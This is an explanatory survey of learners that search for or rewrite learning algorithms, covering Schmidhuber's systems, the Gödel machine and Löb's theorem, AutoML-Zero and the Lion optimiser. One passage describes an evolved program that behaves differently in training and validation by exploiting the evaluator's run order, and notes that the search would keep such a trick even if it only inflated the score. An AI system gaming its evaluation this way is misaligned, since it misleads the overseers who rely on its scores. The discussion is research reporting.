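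The learner cannot edit the rule that undoes its changes, a rule the 1995 revision labels "unmodifiable". Like EURISKO after Lenat's group added its protected code, the system can rewrite most of itself but not the part that evaluates it. It can use an instruction called EndSelfMod to delay a checkpoint until it has received more rewards, though waiting lowers its reward rate.

### What the self-modifying learners achieved

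In one of Schmidhuber's early tests, the learner had to write the correct number into each of 30 variables, and every thousand time steps it earned a point for each correct one. After a billion steps, it averaged 23.7 points, while a version without self-modification averaged 1.4. In a small maze, the self-modifying learner cut the average trip to the goal to about 80 steps, compared with more than 12,000 for the other version.

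These gaps are weaker evidence about self-reference than they seem. The learner changes its behaviour only by changing its own probabilities, so the version that couldn't do this couldn't learn at all. Schmidhuber says he meant the tests to illustrate how the system works, not to compare it with other learners.

The 1997 experiments used harder tasks. In one, the learner had to compute a series of formulas that ended with $(x+y-z)^8$. It succeeded after about 100 million trials, whereas Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about $10^{17}$. Much of this success came from the order of the tasks, which began with $x+y$ and gradually became harder. The learner made about 500,000 changes to itself and kept only about 200. It greatly increased its use of IncProb early in the run and reduced it near the end, when there was little left to learn. This suggests that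 it was adjusting its own learning, although Schmidhuber and colleagues say it is quite difficult to tell how much it used self-modification to improve its self-modification.

In another experiment, two agents had to find keys and open doors for each other before one of them could reach a goal. Self-modification made the average trial 60 times shorter. Several versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method with a fixed learning rule, couldn't solve the task. But these agents saw only part of their surroundings, and the usual guarantees for Q-learning don't hold in that case, so it wasn't a strong baseline.

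### Levin search and OOPS

Levin search, which Leonid Levin described in 1973, searches over programs without ever changing itself. It gives every program a probability, usually lower for longer programs, and divides its time in proportion. With a time limit of $T$ steps, a program with probability $P$ gets $P \times T$ steps. If no program solves the problem, the search doubles $T$ and starts again. For example, a 10-bit program with probability 1/1024 gets about a thousand steps when $T$ is a million. The search therefore reaches short, fast programs first and never gets stuck on one that runs forever.

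If a program with probability $P$ solves the problem in $t$ steps, Levin search finds it in roughly $t/P$ steps. The factor $1/P$ stays the same however large the problem becomes, so in theory the search is as fast as the best program, up to a constant. For a 100-bit program, that constant is about $10^{30}$. Constants this large make the search impractical, a limitation Levin himself acknowledged in a remark quoted in Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*.

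The method can still work when a short solution exists. Schmidhuber and colleagues used a restricted version to search for a program that steers an agent through a maze with 952 open squares. The agent can sense only whether the way ahead, to the left or to the right is clear. After about 97 million steps, the search found a four-instruction program that follows a shortest path. Q-learning with similarly limited information failed to find the goal in a billion steps, but needed only about 700,000 when given the agent's exact position.

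Levin search also carries nothing over from one problem to the next, so Schmidhuber and colleagues tried an adaptive version, which raises the probabilities of the instructions in each solution it finds. The rule for raising them is fixed, which means the search doesn't change how it learns. It can also overfit, because favoring the instructions in the best program for one goal in a maze may make the program for the next goal harder to find. When they added the success-story algorithm to undo such changes, the total time on a series of maze tasks fell from 1.82 million steps to 0.87 million. The algorithm is therefore useful even for a learner that doesn't rewrite its own learning method.

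A small modern re-implementation, cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, had more mixed results. It applies the undoing rule to an ordinary gradient-based learner on four maze tasks in a row. The learner reached the goal in 83% of its later attempts with the rule and 70% without it, but a learner that started from scratch on every task reached it every time. The maze has only 25 squares and is easy to relearn, so there was little to gain from remembering earlier tasks.

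Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), introduced in 2002, keeps its earlier solutions unchanged. For each new task, it spends half its time trying to extend its most recent successful program and the other half trying new programs, which may call the old ones or edit copies of them. If the old solutions don't help, the search slows by only a small constant factor, which avoids the adaptive version's risk of overfitting.

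OOPS allows a limited kind of self-reference. It runs each program while still writing it, and the program's early instructions can change the probabilities of later ones. A candidate can therefore temporarily alter the proposer, but it can't change how OOPS divides its time or selects what to keep.

In Schmidhuber's main experiment, OOPS first solved 30 simple tasks of printing a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. It then worked on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms* reports that after about four days OOPS found one program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks up to 30, which takes more than a billion moves with 30 disks. The program begins by raising the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier solution, which made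 the search about a thousand times faster.

This search clearly benefits from changing its own proposer. But Schmidhuber chose the earlier tasks to teach it about recursion, which the puzzle also needs, and the search produced a program that solves a puzzle rather than a learning algorithm.

### The Gödel machine

The success-story algorithm relies on evidence that can mislead it. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) explains that Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine because the algorithm didn't guarantee the best possible self-improvements. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability.

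The initial program has two parts that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, which acts in the environment. The other is a proof searcher, which starts with a set of axioms. These describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory;
- the program's own initial code, including the proof searcher;
- whatever the designer knows about the environment, which may be only probabilities;
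- the rewards, the costs of computing, and the utility that the machine should maximise.

A program can contain a full description of itself without going round in circles, just as a program can print its own source code. The utility is typically the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life, at time $T$:

$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The proof searcher uses a form of Levin search to test short programs that write proofs, and each of these can also propose a replacement for the machine's code. It looks for a proof of one kind of statement, called the target theorem:

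$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1)$$

When the machine finds such a proof, it checks that $t_1$ hasn't passed, waits until then and runs the replacement. The replacement may overwrite any of the old software, including the proof searcher and even the utility function. However, a new utility function has to be better according to the old one, so the machine can't simply give itself a goal that is easier to satisfy.

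Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine makes in this way is "globally optimal". His reasoning depends on the fact that if the machine doesn't switch, its present program keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one rewrite would bring the machine 110 points over the rest of its life, but that if it waited, it would soon find another that would bring it 130. Not switching is then worth 130 points, so it is false that switching to the first rewrite is better, and the machine can't prove it from sound axioms.

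The theorem requires a formal utility function and assumes that the axioms are consistent. In practice, the axioms must also be true, because a consistent set can still misdescribe the environment and let the machine prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. A rewrite is "optimal" only in the sense that switching now is better than waiting for the present proof searcher to find something else. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, so it holds even for a machine that never proves anything.

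### Are the proofs within reach?

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, even one that would work very well. He gives several reasons why it could still find useful improvements. The machine only has to prove that a rewrite is worth more than carrying on without it, not calculate the rewrite's value. For instance, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time needed to change the code. According to some theorems, no general method can decide what an arbitrary program does, but these theorems concern infinitely many cases, and a real machine faces only a limited number in its lifetime.

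A fixed proof searcher can't make such improvements to itself. Marcus Hutter designed one that is nearly as fast as the fastest program that provably solves a given problem, apart from a fixed amount of extra time. In Schmidhuber's example, it might take $n^3 + 10^{1000}$ steps where the best program takes $n^3$. A Gödel machine could in principle remove some of that extra time, but it would first have to use its original, slow searcher to find a proof justifying the change.

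Schmidhuber's remaining reply is that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, people couldn't do much either. This is less convincing because people constantly adopt improvements they can't prove, after trying them and seeing them work, and his own success-story algorithm does the same. Better theorem provers would help with only part of the problem. To prove that a new learning rule will earn more reward in a messy environment, the machine needs axioms from which this follows, and for most real tasks nobody knows how to write them. *Gödel Machines* reports no experiments. Researchers have since named coding agents after the design, but these agents test their rewrites instead of proving them useful.

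### The self-trust problem

Another difficulty would remain even with good axioms and unlimited computing time. Before a machine replaces itself with a successor that also acts on proofs, it should ideally establish that whatever the successor proves is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the machine can't establish this even for its own present reasoning.

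The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it for any formal system $\Sigma$ at least as powerful as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers:

$$\text{if } \Sigma \vdash (\mathrm{Prov}(X) \to X), \text{ then } \Sigma \vdash X$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves", and $\mathrm{Prov}(X)$ means that $\Sigma$ can prove $X$. So if $\Sigma$ can prove that $X$ is true whenever $\Sigma$ can prove $X$, then $\Sigma$ can already prove $X$. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that a proof system therefore can't establish that its proofs of a statement are reliable unless it can already prove that statement.

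For example, a system that could prove "if I can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" could also prove that 0 = 1, and would be worthless. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true, and it can't prove this about a successor that uses the same axioms either. A machine could approve the successor's actions one at a time by proving for itself that each is safe, but then it would have to do all of the successor's reasoning in advance.

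A formal system can prove that a weaker one is consistent. For example, ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, can prove that any finite selection of its own axioms is consistent. But a machine that approved only successors with weaker systems would lose some of its reasoning power with every rewrite.

Schmidhuber argues that the proof of a Gödel machine's first rewrite already takes into account whether later rewrites might be destructive. Löb's theorem suggests that such a proof will often be hard to find. If the new program will also rewrite itself based on proofs, the obvious way to show that those rewrites will be good is to show that the axioms prove only true statements, which the machine can't do. Without a proof, the machine leaves its code unchanged. It may still be able to justify small changes that don't alter its proof searcher, because the same later rewrites would follow with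 or without those changes. The theorem is a bigger obstacle to the large changes that make recursive self-improvement attractive.

One possible way around the problem is to use a weaker logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent uses them to reason about itself, and offers two weaker logics that don't. Another possibility is to give up certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a system that uses heuristic arguments to estimate how likely statements are to be true. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to such a system, so it might be able to trust itself, but nobody yet knows in enough detail how it would work. Schmidhuber also describes a probabilistic Gödel machine, whose theorems hold only with some probability, and says this avoids certain consistency problems.

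*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* proposes a more restrictive remedy. The successor may prove theorems but not act on them, so the original machine still makes the decisions. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean keeping part of its search code fixed.

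## How did AutoML-Zero find learning algorithms without improving itself?

Esteban Real and three colleagues at Google ran AutoML-Zero in 2019. Unlike EURISKO and Schmidhuber's designs, which attempted self-editing, AutoML-Zero uses a search procedure that stays the same throughout a run. It showed that a fixed search procedure can assemble a whole learning algorithm from little more than school mathematics.

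### Three functions and a small memory

Each candidate consists of three functions. Setup runs once and can put starting values in memory. Predict receives the features of one example (the numbers that describe it) and writes a prediction to a fixed memory address. Learn then receives the correct answer (the label) and can change anything in memory. The evaluator runs Predict and then Learn on each training example. It then runs Predict alone on the validation examples and measures the error.

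The memory has separate addresses for scalars (single numbers), vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (tables of numbers). The main experiments used 8 scalars, 14 vectors and 3 matrices, all starting at zero. The three functions share this memory, and Learn can affect later predictions only by writing values there that Predict reads. A program doesn't need a neural network or weights, and its Learn function can be empty.

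The instructions come from a list of 65 operations. Real and colleagues chose them from the arithmetic, trigonometry, linear algebra and statistics that a school curriculum might cover before calculus. They deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning, so a program that follows a gradient has to compute it from simpler operations.

### How the search runs

AutoML-Zero uses ordinary evolutionary search. The main experiments began with populations of 100 empty programs, and each cycle copied the best of ten chosen at random and removed the oldest program, however good it was. A program can therefore last only through its descendants. The search tests each descendant anew, so one program's lucky score can't let its descendants dominate the population for long.

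There are three kinds of mutation:

- inserting a random instruction, or removing one, with removal twice as likely so that programs don't keep growing;
- replacing all the instructions in one of the three functions with random ones;
- changing one argument of one instruction, such as the address it reads from or the value of a constant.

The search tests an enormous number of programs, so each test has to be quick. Real and colleagues made small tasks from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Each task is to distinguish two classes, such as cats and trucks, which gives 45 possible pairs. Random projections shrink each picture from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. With 100 projections of each pair, there were 4,500 tasks. The search used the tasks from 36 pairs, and Real and colleagues held out those from the other nine to choose among the winning programs.

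Many mutations have no effect, such as adding an instruction whose result the program never uses. The evaluator therefore runs each new program for ten training steps and ten validation steps, and turns the twenty predictions into a fingerprint. If an earlier program had the same fingerprint, the new one gets the same score without a full test. This made the search about four times faster. The duplicate stays in the population, because two programs that behave identically now may behave differently after another mutation.

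The evaluator also stops testing weak candidates early. A program whose accuracy is below the 75th percentile of the population gets no more training, which saves about three-quarters of the computation. The evaluator also stops programs that produce infinite values or run more than four times as long as a plain neural network. With these shortcuts, one processor core gets through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. The main search used 10,000 processes, each with its own core and population, which regularly exchanged programs through a central server. The usual five-day run adds up to about 137 years of computing on a single core.

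These refinements made a large difference. In a smaller version of the search, a basic setup without them never beat a plain neural network in 30 runs, while the full setup did so in 16. But people designed all the refinements. AutoML-Zero could not detect that it was testing the same program repeatedly, or write a cache to prevent it.

### How rare are programs that learn?

To measure how difficult the search is, Real and colleagues generated programs at random and counted how many were acceptable, meaning that they had a lower error than a standard hand-written method. The simplest tasks were linear regression, where the label is a weighted sum of eight features and the weights differ from task to task. Affine regression adds a constant to the sum. In some tests the search had to find the whole program, and in others only its Learn function. They then compared random search with evolutionary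 search, allowing both the same total number of programs:

| What the search had to find | Acceptable programs | Success rate of evolution compared with random search |
|---|---|---|
| Learn function for linear regression | 1 in 10⁶ | 2.9 times |
| Whole program for linear regression | 1 in 10⁷ | 5.6 times |
| Learn function for affine regression | 1 in 10⁹ | 150 times |
| Whole program for affine regression | 1 in 10¹² | 23,000 times |

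A rough calculation shows where such numbers come from. The Learn function for linear regression needs four instructions, and in this test the search could choose from four operations, four scalar addresses and three vector addresses. The first instruction subtracts the prediction from the label. A random instruction has a one in four chance of being a subtraction and a one in sixteen chance of reading the right two numbers in the right order, so the combined chance is one in 64. The other three instructions multiply the error by the learning rate, multiply the result by the features, and add this to the weights. Their chances are about one in 32, one in 48 and one in 54. The chance of getting all four right is therefore about one in five million. The same method can be written in several ways, which helps explain why the measured figure is closer to one in a million.

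Random search would have to try about 10⁷ programs on average to find an acceptable one for linear regression, which would take one core about 17 minutes at 10,000 programs a second. Affine regression would take 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years. On 10,000 cores, the two searches would take a tenth of a second and just under three hours. With its 23,000-fold advantage, evolution would take about 72 minutes on one core for affine regression, instead of three years.

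The search was much harder in the main experiments than in these tests, where Real and colleagues allowed only the operations that a known solution needs and fixed each function at the right length. In the main experiments, Learn could use 58 operations. For the four instructions above, choosing from 58 operations instead of four makes the right combination about 44,000 times rarer, and the additional memory addresses make it rarer still.

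Evolution has an advantage over random search here because partly correct programs score better than bad ones. A program with rough fixed weights predicts better than an empty one, and a program that crudely corrects its weights does better still. On nonlinear data, where the label is not a weighted sum of the inputs, random search found nothing.

### Backpropagation from random programs

For the nonlinear tests, Real and colleagues produced the labels using small neural networks with random weights. This guaranteed that a good program existed, and they wanted to see whether the search could find it. Each network had two layers. The first combined the features into several intermediate values, called hidden units, and replaced negative values with zero (ReLU). The second combined the hidden units into one number.

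When the search scored candidates on 100 tasks, each with different weights, it found the program below. The descriptions are simplified.

| Function | Instruction | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | `m1 = gaussian(-1e-10, 9e-09)` | Gives the first layer random weights very close to zero |
| | `s3 = 4.1` | Sets the learning rate |
| | `v4 = gaussian(-0.033, 0.01)` | Gives the second layer random weights |
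| Predict | `v6 = dot(m1, v0)` | Combines the features using the first layer's weights |
| | `v7 = maximum(0, v6)` | Replaces negative values with zero |
| | `s1 = dot(v7, v4)` | Combines the hidden units into a prediction |
| Learn | `v3 = heaviside(v6, 1.0)` | Marks active hidden units with 1 and the others with 0 |
| | `s1 = s0 - s1` | Subtracts the prediction from the label to get the error |
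| | `s2 = s1 * s3` | Multiplies the error by the learning rate |
| | `v2 = s2 * v3` | Assigns this scaled error to the active units only |
| | `v3 = v2 * v4` | Multiplies each unit's error by its second-layer weight |
| | `m0 = outer(v3, v0)` | Multiplies the results by the features to get a change for every first-layer weight |
| | `m1 = m1 + m0` | Changes the first layer's weights |
| | `v4 = v2 + v4` | Changes the second layer's weights |

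Backpropagation appears in the middle of Learn. A hidden unit affects the prediction through its second-layer weight, so its share of the blame for an error depends on the same weight. The instruction `v3 = v2 * v4` sends the error back through these weights, and the next one works out what each first-layer weight contributed. If $x$ is the list of features, $W$ and $w$ are the weights of the two layers, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction for the label $y$, then the first-layer change is

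$$\Delta W = \eta\,(y-\hat{y})\,(w \odot g)\,x^{\top}$$

where $g$ holds a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. This is exactly what calculus gives for the squared error. The order of the last two instructions is right too, since the program uses the old second-layer weights before it changes them.

The evolved program only approximates the gradient step for the second-layer weights. The exact step would multiply the scaled error by each unit's value, so a strongly active unit's weight would change more than a weakly active one's. The program multiplies by 1 or 0 instead, so every active unit's weight changes by the same amount, though still in the correct direction.

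For example, take two features with values 1 and 2, and a learning rate of 0.1. The first hidden unit has weights of 1 and 0, so its value is 1. The second has weights of 0 and −1, so its value is −2, which ReLU turns into zero. Both second-layer weights are 0.5, so the prediction is 0.5. If the label is 1.5, the error is 1 and the scaled error is 0.1. The first unit's weights become 1.05 and 0.1, and its second-layer weight becomes 0.6. The second unit was inactive, so none of its weights change. The program would now predict 0.75 on the same example.

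Real and colleagues gave this search a good deal of help. They allowed only the operations that appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, which meant eight for Learn, and the evolved Learn function uses each once. They also fixed the length of each function and started from random programs instead of empty ones. The search still had to find out how to combine the operations, so this was far less help than including backpropagation among them would have been.

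### Why many tasks lead to learning

With only one task, the search settled on constant weights, which can give perfect predictions from the first example without a working Learn function.

When the weights differ from task to task, a program can't succeed by hard-coding one task's weights, because matching one task in 100 barely changes the median score. The features come from the same random distribution in every task, so only the labels can identify the task, and only Learn receives them. To do well on most tasks, a program therefore has to learn, using memory to carry information from the labels to Predict.

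The experiment is a single run, and Real and colleagues varied the amount of training data along with the number of tasks. But the argument holds for any search of this kind. If the tasks have different answers, a program with a fixed answer scores badly, however the search writes programs and whether or not it can improve itself. Varied tasks only remove the reward for programs that don't learn, and the search still has to find a path of gradual improvements to one that does.

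Adding a second dataset had a less certain effect. In the smaller version of the search, 4 of 30 runs beat a plain neural network on new CIFAR-10 tasks when the search used only CIFAR-10. When half the processes used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 8 runs did, but the difference could be due to chance. When all the processes used MNIST, no run succeeded. Variety seems to help only if some of the search tasks resemble those used for the final evaluation.

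### Starting from empty programs

In the main experiments, the functions could grow and shrink, and Predict and Learn could each draw from 58 operations. Real and colleagues report that the first useful programs were linear models with fixed weights. Gradient descent appeared later in a flawed form, which further mutations soon fixed. The search then added techniques such as random starting weights and better control over the size of each weight update.

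Real and colleagues ran 20 of these experiments and tested each winner on pairs of classes that the search hadn't used. The winner beat a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent in 13 of the experiments. A fair coin gives at least 13 heads in 20 tosses about 13% of the time, so a typical run roughly matched the hand-designed network. This is still impressive for a search that started with empty programs.

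They then took the best program and tested it on full-size pictures, after tuning its three constants. They also tuned a two-layer network and a linear model, using as much computation as they had spent on finding and tuning the evolved program. All the tasks have two classes, so guessing would be right about half the time:

| Dataset | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
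| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| ImageNet (reduced in size) | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

On CIFAR-10, the evolved program made about a tenth fewer errors than the network. The gap is much larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the test pictures weren't used in the search. The results on the other three datasets are more important, because they show that the program's advantage wasn't specific to CIFAR-10. But the network it beat is simple and performed far below the best image classifiers of 2020.

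The winning program isn't a standard neural network. Its prediction is

$$\hat{y} = (x+u)^{\top}\, W\, (x-u)$$

where $u$ is a list of random numbers. Without the noise, this multiplies every pair of features together and gives each product its own weight, so the program can respond to combinations of features. A linear model can't do this. The program also scales each gradient to the same length before using it, so that the size of the gradient doesn't determine the size of the correction.

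The program's most useful technique is a form of weight averaging. During training, it keeps a running total of its weights, and it uses this total to make its final predictions. The total gives the same answers as an average would, because dividing every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which class the program chooses. Removing this technique lowered accuracy by 4.11 percentage points. Removing the products of features lowered it by 1.46 points, removing the scaling of gradients by 1.20, and removing the noise by only 0.16.

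The program can switch to the total because the evaluator runs Learn after Predict during training but not during validation. At the end of Predict, the program copies the total over its working weights. During training, Learn then restores the latest weights, so the copy has no effect. During validation, the total stays in place. The program therefore behaves differently in training and validation, although it has no instruction for telling them apart. The result here is a legitimate technique that people had already invented, but the search would have kept the trick just as readily if it had raised the score without improving the program's learning.

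### Different tasks, different algorithms

Real and colleagues also changed the tasks to see whether the search would find different techniques. To save time, they started from the two-layer network found earlier. With only 80 training examples per task, the search added random noise to the hidden units before the ReLU step in 8 of 30 runs, compared with none of the 30 runs with 800 examples. This technique, known as a noisy ReLU, makes it harder for a network to memorise its examples.

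Next, AutoML-Zero gave the programs 800 examples but only ten passes through them. All 30 runs produced programs that reduced the learning rate during training, which allows large corrections at first and finer ones later. With 100 passes, only 3 of 30 did. One program used an unusual method: it replaced its learning rate with the arctangent of that rate after every example, which lowers it from 0.37 to about 0.014 over 8,000 training steps.

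When the tasks had ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs calculated the learning rate from the average of a weight matrix, compared with none of 30 runs on the two-class tasks. The comparison leaves little doubt that the tasks caused the change, but Real and colleagues don't know why, and the comparison doesn't show what the technique does.

These are the strongest results in the study, because each has a control group that differs in only one respect. They also show how much the people running a fixed search can influence which technique it finds by choosing tasks that favour one, even though they can't specify the technique directly.

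### What the search couldn't do

The search space excluded some important methods. Programs processed one example at a time, which ruled out batch normalisation, a technique that adjusts values using the statistics of a whole group of examples. The simple operations also couldn't express convolution, which applies the same small filter across an entire picture. Programs couldn't use loops or define reusable functions, so the search would have had to find each layer of a deeper network separately.

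Some programs also contained values that fitted only the search tasks. In one, the learning rate was the length of a vector, which happened to be a good learning rate for pictures reduced to 16 numbers. On full-size pictures the vector had a different length, and the program's accuracy could drop sharply. This is like hard-coding the weights, except that here the learning method relied on something all the search tasks had in common. Tuning the constants doesn't help, because the learning rate isn't stored as a constant. Real and colleagues had to read the code, find such expressions and replace them by hand.

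Working out what the code did was slow, even though every line could be read. The best program had 26 instructions, and an automatic check found that nine of them had no effect on its predictions. To understand the rest, Real and colleagues borrowed methods from genetics. They removed pieces of code to see whether accuracy fell, then inserted the useful pieces into simpler programs to see whether their accuracy rose. Of the six pieces of the best program they had picked out as interesting, two turned out to make no difference.

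In their 2020 article, Real and colleagues called the work preliminary and said they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms". The search found backpropagation, weight averaging and the noisy ReLU, all of which were already known. It was good at rediscovering ideas on small problems but needed too much compute to run on large ones.

### Later searches of the same kind

Part of the search's computation was repeated work. Gillard, Jonany and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning*, studied the fingerprint method in AutoML-Zero's original space and in several other searches. In every experiment with a cache of earlier scores, more than half of the candidates behaved like a program that the search had already tested. Schmidhuber had argued that fixed mutation operators waste effort, and this proportion is a measure of that waste.

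Suppose that a full test takes 10,000 training steps, a fingerprint takes 30, and 80% of candidates are repeats. The average candidate then takes 30 steps plus a fifth of 10,000, or 2,030 steps, which makes the search almost five times faster. Gillard and colleagues measured gains of between two and ten times. They also retested the winners on new data and found that the faster searches hadn't simply overfitted. When scores are noisy, though, a cache lets a program that got a high score by luck keep it each time the program reappears. They suggest using the repeats to compute an average score instead, and early tests were promising.

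Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*, applied the method to robots instead of images. Their system, AutoRobotics-Zero, searches for programs that control a simulated four-legged robot, one of whose legs can stop working at any moment. The program isn't told when this happens, so it has to react to the change in the robot's movements. The researchers also removed one of AutoML-Zero's limits by letting the search create up to six additional functions, which the main program can call when a condition holds.

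The best program, which has 608 parameters, kept the robot from falling whichever leg failed, although it had trouble moving forward after losing the front left one. Two neural networks with more than 2,500 and 9,000 parameters did worse, as one could cope with losing only one particular leg and the other couldn't cope with losing any. However, Kelly and colleagues needed 20 repeats of the search to find this program, and time limits restricted each network to a million trials. The program is also a policy that adjusts itself as it runs, not a learning algorithm that trains a new policy for each problem.

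A second experiment in the same study supports the argument about varied tasks. The program had to balance a pole on a cart while the track tilted, the joints stiffened or the motor changed strength. Programs evolved under constant conditions couldn't handle these changes, but programs that had experienced them during the search could. The same was true of a neural network with memory, which suggests that the adaptability came from the tasks more than from the search method. The network did slightly better than the evolved programs when the changes were gradual, but worse when they were sudden. One evolved program needed only 11 variables, and Kelly and colleagues showed that it was a generalised form of a controller that engineers have used for decades.

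Evolution can also start from a program written by a person. *AlphaEvolve* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used AutoML-Zero's three functions to predict the returns of 1,026 stocks. (Google DeepMind later gave the same name to a different system.) It removed instructions that didn't affect a program's prediction and took the fingerprint from the remaining code, without running it. This raised the number of programs covered in one 60-hour search from 19,500 to 309,700. In the first round, starting from an expert's formula gave better results than starting from an empty program, a random one or a neural network.

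The best program had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 21.3, compared with 13.0 for an older evolutionary method and 5.4 for a neural network. A ratio of 21 would be extraordinary for a real fund, but this one covers only 116 days of trading and doesn't subtract trading costs. A more informative test removed the function that updates each program's parameters during training. The best program's Sharpe ratio hardly changed, though its predictions became somewhat less accurate. Cui and colleagues had treated each stock as a separate task, but one formula apparently worked well enough for all of them, so there was little to gain from learning. Two other programs lost all their returns without the update function, so some of the programs the search found did depend on learning.

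Other researchers still evolved programs but changed what they searched for. *AutoNumerics-Zero* (2023) searches for mathematical functions, and narrower searches, such as the one that found the optimiser Lion, look for one part of a learning algorithm. The largest change was to have a language model write the candidate programs, as in FunSearch, which *RecRSI* (2026) places in a line of work that begins with AutoML-Zero.

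## Which learning algorithms has program search found, and what does the search cost?

AutoML-Zero built its programs from school-level math operations, so it had to test enormous numbers of candidates. Other searches start with bigger pieces, such as a gradient or a whole neural network, and look for just one part of a learning algorithm. They need to test far fewer candidates, but each test usually takes much longer, and they can find only what can be built from those pieces.

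### Early searches and derivations

One early target was the learning rule, the formula that changes a neural network's weights after each example. Researchers had mostly fixed the rule's form themselves and used evolutionary search to tune its coefficients. In *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule*, Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1994) let the search change the form as well. Their network had only four neurons, which kept each test short on the computers of the time.

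A system can also derive a learning program without testing any candidates. AutoBayes, which Bernd Fischer and Johann Schumann developed at NASA's Ames Research Center, starts from a statistical model of how the data arose. Suppose the user states that each measurement $x_i$ is an unknown value $\mu$ plus normally distributed noise, and asks for the most likely $\mu$. Calculus gives the condition $\sum_i (x_i - \mu) = 0$, so the answer is the average of the measurements, and AutoBayes writes a program that computes it. If the measurements come from several unidentified sources, there is no such formula, so AutoBayes uses a template for a standard method that alternates between guessing which source each measurement came from and re-estimating the sources' values. People have to supply both the model and the templates.

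Glass-box synthesis, proposed in 2017, lies between derivation and blind testing. Most searchers get only a score from the evaluator, but here the searcher can also read the program that calculates it. If that program checks whether an answer divides two given numbers, for example, the solution may well need division too. The searcher learns such associations from problems it has already solved, and after four rounds of this it typically solved about 70% of its targets. In principle the method covers learning algorithms, since a program also calculates the validation loss. But the test problems came from number theory, text processing and algebra, where the scoring program contains more clues about the solution than the formula for a classifier's error does about how to train one.

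### Lion, an evolved optimiser

An optimiser turns gradients into changes to the weights. Large networks are usually trained with Adam or AdamW, a version that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay). For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradients, called the momentum, and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so a weight with erratic gradients moves in smaller steps.

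In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a better optimiser. Each candidate is a function that receives the weights, their gradients and the learning rate, and returns the change to make to the weights. AutoML-Zero, by contrast, had to discover how to compute gradients. Each candidate also has two variables that carry information from one step to the next, the same number as AdamW. A program can contain any number of instructions, drawn from 45 mathematical functions.

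Good programs were rare even in this space. The best of two million random programs was much worse than AdamW on a low-compute test task, so the team started the evolutionary search from AdamW. The search kept 1,000 programs, and in each cycle it picked two at random and mutated the better one. A search that could change only AdamW's constants did clearly worse, even with four times as much computation, so the new instructions must have improved on what tuning alone could achieve.

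Before running a candidate, the evaluator traced how its output depended on its inputs to find errors, useless instructions and programs equivalent to earlier ones. About 89% of the candidates were repeats, so reusing old scores cut the computation roughly tenfold. The remaining 20,000 to 30,000 candidates in each run each had to train a small network, which took up to 20 minutes on one TPU v2 chip. A run occupied 100 chips for three days, and the whole project took about 3,000 chip-days. One AutoML-Zero process could evaluate 20,000 to 30,000 programs in 15 seconds or less.

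A program that works well on small networks may not work well on large ones. The training runs that Chen and colleagues cared about could be more than 10,000 times larger than their tests. As a search went on, scores on the small tests often kept rising while results on a larger task got worse, which the team calls meta-overfitting. This began early in half of 50 search runs, and the runs in which it began late tended to produce better programs. The team tried the best programs on tasks ten times larger than the tests and then a hundred times larger, dropping those that failed to beat the baseline.

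### From the evolved program to Lion

An automatic check removed the useless instructions from the winning program, and people simplified what remained. In the code below, `interp(x, y, a)` means $(1-a)x + ay$.

| Evolved instructions | What Chen and colleagues did with them |
|---|---|
| `g = clip(g, lr)`, `g = arcsin(g)` | Removed them, since quality didn't drop |
| `m = interp(g, v, 0.899)` | Kept this average and rounded the constant to 0.9 |
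| `v = interp(g, m, 1.109)` | Merged this with the line above into one running average |
| `m2 = m * m`, `abs_m = sqrt(m2)`, `update = m / abs_m` | Replaced all three with `sign` |
| `wd = w * 0.4602`, `update = update + wd` | Kept this as weight decay of adjustable strength |
| `m = cosh(update)` | Removed it, because the next step overwrites `m` |
| `lr = lr * 0.0002`, `update = update * lr` | Kept this as an adjustable learning rate |

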